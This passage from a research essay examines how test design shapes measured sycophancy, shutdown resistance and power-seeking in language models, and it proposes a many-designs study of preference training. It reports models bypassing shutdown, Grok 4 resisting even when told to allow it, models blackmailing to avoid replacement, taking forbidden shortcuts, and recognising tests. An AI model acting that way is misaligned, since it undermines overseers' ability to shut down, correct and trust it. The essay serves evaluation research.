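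The scoring also differed between the formats. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap. Gringras says the figures describe the whole procedure and not a change in the models' underlying safety.

However, a judge being equally lenient with every model would not explain why the sycophancy gap varied so much between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher on open-ended questions than on multiple choice (75.0% against 42.1%), while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher (60.0% against 57.1%). GPT-5.2 ranked first of the five models on multiple choice and Claude ranked first on open-ended questions, but the two rankings were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

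Gringras did not test power-seeking, but the sycophancy questions, which had the largest gap, come from the same collection as Perez and colleagues' questions about power. A model's stated desire for power probably also depends on whether it answers by picking a letter or writing a paragraph, though the direction and size of the effect are unknown.

### The dispute over shutdown instructions

Shutdown experiments show how much a few words can change a behavioral measure. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, they warned the model in a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it bypassed the shutdown and answered later problems.

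*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% when the researchers wrote that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

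Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was dealing with | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
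| Advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| A statement that the shutdown has priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown only after it has finished the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to submit the answers early, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful bypasses. A model that looked around first and then accepted the shutdown would fail Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test but pass Palisade's.

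The successful instruction gave the shutdown priority and also told the model to comply by requesting the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining the procedure rather than from giving the shutdown priority.

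In BlueDot's small replication, *Shutdown resistance revisited*, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own test. With wording based on the DeepMind version, it did so in none of 100 runs. The replication used Palisade's scoring rule, so DeepMind's stricter rule cannot explain the drop to zero.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. A member of the Palisade team says the group never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agrees that the models resisted largely to finish the task. He also pointed out that the priority instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model, and that researchers can find a prompt to remove almost any behavior without learning why it happens. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment, where it worked less well than their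 own wording. They took this as further evidence that the behavior depends on wording. They did not report results for Grok 4, the model on which Palisade's clarifications had the least effect.

A critic in the discussion below the DeepMind post suggested instead that the models may recognize that staying on helps them achieve their goals but give more weight to explicit instructions. A clear instruction would then hide the tendency to try to stay on without removing it, and nobody can write instructions in advance for every situation. A defender of the DeepMind interpretation replied that a goal that one sentence can override is far less worrying than one that persists across contexts.

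Palisade's rates are good evidence of what some models do when their instructions conflict, which will also happen in ordinary use, but weak evidence of power-seeking in the sense of seeking more than the task requires, because a model has to stay on to finish its math problems. The last row of the table is a better test, because staying on no longer serves the task once a model has submitted its answers. In that condition, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied with shutdown in all 2,000 runs.

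In an Anthropic experiment quoted in the same discussion, by contrast, most models in a fictional company still used blackmail to avoid replacement after the researchers removed any conflict between the models' goals and the company's. The researchers suspected a combination of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Without a competing goal, then, the share of tested models that resisted ranged from none to most, depending on the scenario.

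Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one task in which no serious harm could occur, and that the problem is mostly with Grok 4. The second point is true only for models given the clearer instructions. Without them, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown about as often as Grok 4.

### Why power-seeking is the hardest of the three to compare

Many tests of sycophancy and deception produce the behavior in a large share of runs, so a few hundred runs can be enough to detect a difference between models. With 80% power at the 5% significance level, distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 50% takes about 400 runs per model, while distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. SysAdmin had 400 runs per model and Instrumental Choices had 168.

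Claude Opus 4.6 never used the shortcut in 168 runs of Instrumental Choices, and its corrected rate in SysAdmin was 1.03%. These results agree, but the first is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, so almost any low score in SysAdmin would have agreed with it. Each benchmark covered ten models or fewer, and most of the models scored close to zero. Even if the same models took both tests, a single outlier such as Gemini could make the correlation high or low.

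These calculations also treat every run as independent, which overstates how informative the samples are. SysAdmin used the same tasks in the same order every time. In Instrumental Choices, three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. The rate was 10.1% on those three tasks and 1.4% on the other four. A team that wrote only tasks like those four would have reported that the behavior is very rare.

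Researchers who study power-seeking usually have to invent both the opportunity and the temptation, whereas sycophancy researchers can start from ordinary prompts, such as a math question or a request for advice. The model may detect that a power-seeking scenario is invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced text questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply at once, and in 89% of such runs when it had received advance notice. The objection that models may be role-playing in deception tests applies here too.

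Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid this by using realistic office work and giving no hints in the prompt. They found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, although a model can suspect one without writing it down. But the realistic setting meant that most models almost never took a forbidden shortcut while the official route was open, which left very few cases to compare.

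## How a many-designs study of language models would work

The tests of sycophancy, deception and power-seeking described so far come from separate groups, which chose different models and designs. A many-designs study would collect new tests from independent teams and run them all on the same models. A limited search in October 2026, covering preprints and the web but not news reports, found no such study of language model behavior, finished or announced, and no many-analysts study of it either.

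The closest project found used language models as the researchers rather than the subjects. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams in a many-analysts study with autonomous AI analysts. Bertran and colleagues report a similar variety of analyses to that of human teams, without the months it takes to coordinate dozens of research groups.

AI teams could also write the designs for a many-designs study, but their ideas might be too alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which models from different families gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended tasks. Designs from AI teams would probably vary less than designs from people, so the study would underestimate τ.

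### A proposed study of preference training

The proposed study would ask, "Does preference training change how sycophantic a language model is?" The question names no direction, and it suits the format because experts' opinion and the data disagree. Most of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues blamed preference learning for sycophancy, while the three benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* showed changes in both directions. The study would have six steps:

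1. The organizers advertise for teams and draw 45 at random from those that submit a workable design.
2. Each team works without seeing the other designs. It writes the prompts, any scripted replies from the user, and a rule that turns each conversation into a score, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.
3. The teams register their designs before anyone runs them on a model.
4. Other teams rate the quality of each design, and a separate group of researchers predicts its results.
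5. The organizers run every design on matched pairs of models, saved just before and just after preference training.
6. They analyze every design in the same way, as the difference in average score between the two models in a pair.

In each pair, the "before" model should be the one saved after supervised fine-tuning, because base models often produce malformed replies. The "after" model should be the one saved right after preference training rather than the final release, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through another training stage before release. Most of the rise in OLMo 3's opinion score after fine-tuning came from that later stage, and a study that used the final release would wrongly attribute that increase to preference training.

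Registration is harder to enforce than in a study of people. Anyone can download these models, so a team could try twenty versions of its design overnight and register the one with the most striking result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of research that uses language models to label data, in which someone who chose the model and prompt in bad faith could reverse the sign of 68% of the significant effects. The organizers could keep the list of models secret until registration closes, but few developers release a model from every training stage, so teams might guess which models are on it. A rule that allows teams to pilot their designs only on other models would help honest teams.

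Blinding would also be weaker than in the studies by Landy and colleagues, which used unpublished findings, because most teams would already know the usual account of how preference training affects models. The organizers could ask each team beforehand what it expects to find, then check whether teams' results tend to match their expectations.

Unlike in Landy and colleagues' project, the quality raters and the forecasters should be different people, so that predictions don't influence the ratings.

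Huber and colleagues left open whether broad questions cause disagreement. The organizers could test this by giving a random half of the teams a narrower question, such as whether preference training changes how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. With about 22 designs in each half, the study could detect only a large difference in τ.

### Splitting the variation between models and designs

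In the human studies, each participant took only one design for a given question. People remember what they have just done, so a second test of the same idea might give different results. A model starts each conversation afresh, so every model can take every design. The score of model m on design d in conversation r then has five parts:

y_mdr = μ + a_m + b_d + c_md + e_mdr

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is how sycophantic the model is compared with other models, and b_d is how high the design's scores are for all models. The interaction c_md is whatever is specific to that model on that design, and e_mdr is chance variation between conversations. The variances of a_m, b_d, c_md and e_mdr are σ²_m, σ²_d, σ²_md and σ²_e.

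The interaction can be large even when the average effect of a design choice is close to zero. Gringras ran the same sycophancy questions directly and through a "map-reduce" setup, which splits each question into parts for separate model calls and then combines the answers. The share of non-sycophantic answers changed by 0.24 percentage points on average across the models, but it fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

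Researchers who want to compare models need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between them. The generalizability coefficient gives that share:

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_md/n_d + σ²_e/(n_d·n_r))

Here n_d is the number of designs, and n_r is the number of conversations each model has in each design. G ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' average scores in this study and in a second study with the same number of new designs. The variance σ²_d does not appear in G because a design that raises every model's score equally doesn't change how the models compare.

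In an invented example, models' overall sycophancy rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so σ²_m is 100. The interaction variance is larger, at 300. Each conversation gets a yes-or-no score, which has a variance of about 2,000 when the rate is 28%.

| Designs | Conversations per model in each design | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.76 |
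| 45 | 200 | 0.94 |

Running ten times as many conversations in one design barely changes G, while spreading the same 2,000 conversations over ten designs triples it. Reaching a G of 0.8 would take 13 designs.

The conversations also need to cover different questions. In one of Messing's applications, a general-knowledge test, asking each question three times instead of adding new questions produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a better-planned test with the same number of calls.

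Published estimates of G for language models are rare. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a coefficient of the same form to plan how many models and repeated queries an audit of brand recommendations needs. Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for a combined safety score from four benchmarks, and the interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. Eight setups and twelve benchmarks would raise the projected G to only 0.51. However, the four benchmarks measure different things (social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests), so models would be expected to rank differently on them. The study also had only six models, and the confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879.

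For the proposed question, the score is the change during preference training, and each "model" is a matched pair. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports nine such changes, which allow a rough first estimate of G. A standard analysis of variance gives a variance of about 4 squared percentage points between pairs, about 4 between benchmarks, and about 13 for the interaction and sampling error combined. G would then be about 0.47 for the three benchmarks and 0.75 for ten. But with three pairs and three benchmarks, the differences between pairs are far from significant (p = 0.26), so the true G could be zero.

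### The number of designs and models needed

Whether preference training changes sycophancy on average is a separate question, and σ²_d does matter for it. If each design's effect has the same standard error, the standard error of the mean over n_d designs is

√((τ² + SE²) / n_d)

Nobody has measured τ, the standard deviation of true effects across designs, for a question like this. Its median in many-designs studies with human participants was 0.23, in units of Cohen's d. With about 5,000 conversations per model, a single design comparing two models would have a standard error of 0.02. If τ were also 0.23 here, the standard error of the mean effect across designs would be 0.23 for one design, 0.07 for ten and 0.03 for 45.

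Nearly all of that comes from τ, so the study doesn't need 5,000 conversations per model. With 500, each design's standard error would rise to about 0.063, but the standard error of the mean over 45 designs would rise only from 0.034 to 0.036. For three pairs of models, the total would fall from 1.35 million conversations to 135,000.

Detecting an average effect of 0.1 with 80% power at the 5% level would take 42 designs if τ is 0.23 and each design's standard error is 0.02. It would take nine designs if τ is 0.10, which is about what Huber and colleagues found among their better-rated designs, and 126 if τ is 0.40, which is closer to the average in Landy and colleagues' project. The organizers could start with ten or fifteen designs, estimate τ roughly, and then decide how many more to recruit.

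Adding designs does not reduce the error that comes from testing only a few models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* covered three training pipelines, with one preference-training run in each. Suppose the true effect varies between pipelines with a standard deviation of 0.10. Having only three pipelines then adds a standard error of 0.10/√3, or about 0.058, to a conclusion about preference training in general, however many designs the teams write. With 45 designs, this error would be larger than the error from the designs themselves.

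The pipelines may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that models are also linked when developers train one on text from another, because the trained model keeps detectable traces of the other. All three pipelines in the proposed study used text from other models for part of their fine-tuning data.

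Choosing models from different families may not solve this. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and two models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Errors were not clearly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. These correlations don't show how similar the effects of training would be in different pipelines, because they measure only errors. But they are a good reason not to count the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 as two independent tests of preference training.

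Repeating the training could provide more independent evidence. The data and recipes for these pipelines are mostly public, so a well-funded project could run preference training several times from the same starting model, with different preference data each time. It could also give some copies of that model the same amount of extra fine-tuning without preferences, to separate the effect of preferences from that of more training.

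### Effect sizes when answers hardly vary

Cohen's d depends on the spread of scores, which is usually substantial in a human study because people differ a lot. A model may give almost the same answer every time, so even a trivial change can produce a very large d.

Suppose a judge rates praise on a seven-point scale and the average rises by 0.2 after training. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.2. If the model's replies are so uniform that the standard deviation is 0.1, d is 2. If the ratings don't vary at all within either condition, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

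Yes-or-no scores have a similar problem near zero. A rise from 50% to 55% gives a d of 0.10, while a rise from 1% to 6% gives 0.27. So even if training raised every rate by five percentage points, designs could appear to disagree because their baseline rates differ.

Researchers also influence the spread through the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that a model that gives in to the user in 20% of random draws would then appear never to give in, because holding firm is its most likely answer. The auditors instead sampled 20 replies to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Even at temperature zero, results can vary. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation of up to nine percentage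 points in accuracy scores.

The organizers should therefore fix the temperature for all designs and report yes-or-no results in percentage points as well as d. For ratings, they could divide by a standard deviation from a fixed set of other models, so that a model's effect size isn't inflated because its own ratings vary unusually little. Because the study would then have its own scale, the τ of 0.23 from human experiments would be an even less certain guide to its results.

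### Shared error in automated judges

Most designs that use free conversation will need a language model to score the replies. If every team uses the same scoring model, the designs will share its mistakes.

Some of these mistakes cancel out. A judge that is equally strict with both models in a pair does not change the difference between them. But if preference training made replies warmer and the judge scored warmth as flattery, every design with that judge would show a rise in sycophancy. The designs would agree with one another, so τ would be small, and adding more designs with the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

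Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

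where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

Judging sycophancy is a different task, so the correlation could be higher or lower. But Kohli also found only two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two replies, a task closer to the one in the proposed study. Picking more accurate judges might not help, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that higher accuracy does not necessarily make judges' errors more independent.

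Messing's results seem to favor using more judges. He analyzed how three judge models rated the safety of 141 replies. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would reduce the projected standard error by 49% compared with using one of each. A larger design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the design with one judge and one wording.

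The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Messing measured how much judges disagree, and averaging over several judges reduces the effect of that disagreement. Kohli measured mistakes that judges share, which averaging can't remove and comparing judges can't detect.

The organizers would therefore need people to check some of the scores. They could store every conversation, score all of them with judges from several developers, and have people label a sample from each design. The sample should include replies from before and after preference training, so that the organizers can tell whether the judges' errors change between the two. Designs that a program can score, such as multiple-choice questions, would provide a further check.

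### Test recognition and familiar benchmarks

Unlike participants in a human experiment, who know they are in one, a language model may or may not recognize that it is being tested, and recognizing this could change how it behaves.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. If one transcript of each kind is picked at random, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four open models scored between 78% and 81%. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The results show that models can recognize many tests, but not that they change their behavior as a result.

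A model's ability to recognize tests matters most to the proposed study if preference training changes it. A model that gets better at spotting tests might answer more carefully in them but remain just as sycophantic with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of six open models distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, and it tracks this signal through OLMo 3's training stages, including those before and after preference training. The organizers could check for this problem by measuring the same signal for every design. They could also weaken the signal and run the design again, since Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such signals altered safety-relevant behavior.

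Another approach is to disguise the test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this with classic psychology experiments, such as Asch's conformity study, in which people often went along with a group's wrong answer about the lengths of lines. Its prompts either name the experiment or present it as a routine task and, independently, use either the textbook material or invented content, such as strings of symbols in place of lines. Each team in the proposed study could also write a disguised version of its design. If the two versions gave different results, a likely reason would be that the model recognized the original test, although the change of content could also matter.

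The teams may also know the published benchmarks and submit slight variations on them. New questions in an old format may add little. *Don't Blame The Preferences* calculated the internal direction for sycophancy from two sets of questions with no items in common. Both sets described a user's background and opinions before asking for the model's view. The two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.96 in every model checked. If ten teams each wrote new questions in that format, their designs might all test the same idea.

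Banning familiar formats would create the opposite problem. Researchers do use them, so a study without them would probably overstate how much ordinary tests disagree. It would be better to have independent coders group the designs by their closest published benchmark. The organizers could then estimate τ within and between groups, and weight the groups equally so that one popular format does not dominate the average.

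### Free design and systematic variation

Researchers could take one test and systematically vary its features instead of recruiting teams. Baribault and colleagues randomly varied features such as symbols, colors and presentation speed within one basic experiment, an approach that Landy and colleagues contrast with their own.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) applies this method to language models that label tweets as offensive or hateful. Seven models each labeled 3,000 tweets under 12 versions of the task, with three runs per version. The median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version and 0.76 between different versions. Allowing for the choice of model and version multiplied the variance of the estimated share of offensive tweets by 76.7, so a researcher who counted only sampling error would report a standard error almost nine times too small.

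The models' labels also varied more than people's. Estimates ranged over about 5.7 percentage points across the 12 versions for models and about 3 points across the five versions for people. However, a range tends to grow with the number of versions.

Systematic variation is much better than crowdsourcing designs for finding causes. The audit of SycEval changed one feature at a time, so it could separate the effect of naming an answer from the effect of timing. Huber and colleagues' 45 experiments differed in too many ways to separate the effects of individual features.

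The disadvantage is that every version stays within a test the researchers have already chosen. No rewording of SycEval's math questions would produce a test of whether a model overpraises bad stories. If different ideas of sycophancy cause most of the disagreement, an experiment on one template would miss it, and its estimate of τ would be far too low.

Because running models is relatively cheap, the proposed study could use both methods. The teams would first design their tests freely. The organizers would then make several versions of each, changing features that most designs have in common:

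- whether the model picks from a list of answers or writes its own
- whether the user states a particular answer or only objects
- whether instructions about the answer's format come at the start or the end

Three features with two settings each give eight versions of each design, or 360 versions across 45 designs. At 500 conversations per version per model, testing three pairs of models would take about 1.1 million conversations. The organizers could then estimate how much of τ these features explain and how much comes from the remaining differences between the teams' original ideas.

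Some features would suit only some designs. A test of praise has no correct answer for the user to dispute, and a multiple-choice version might no longer measure praise. Messing similarly warns that changing the output format can change what a test measures. The teams should therefore decide, before they run any model, which versions of their design still test the same thing.
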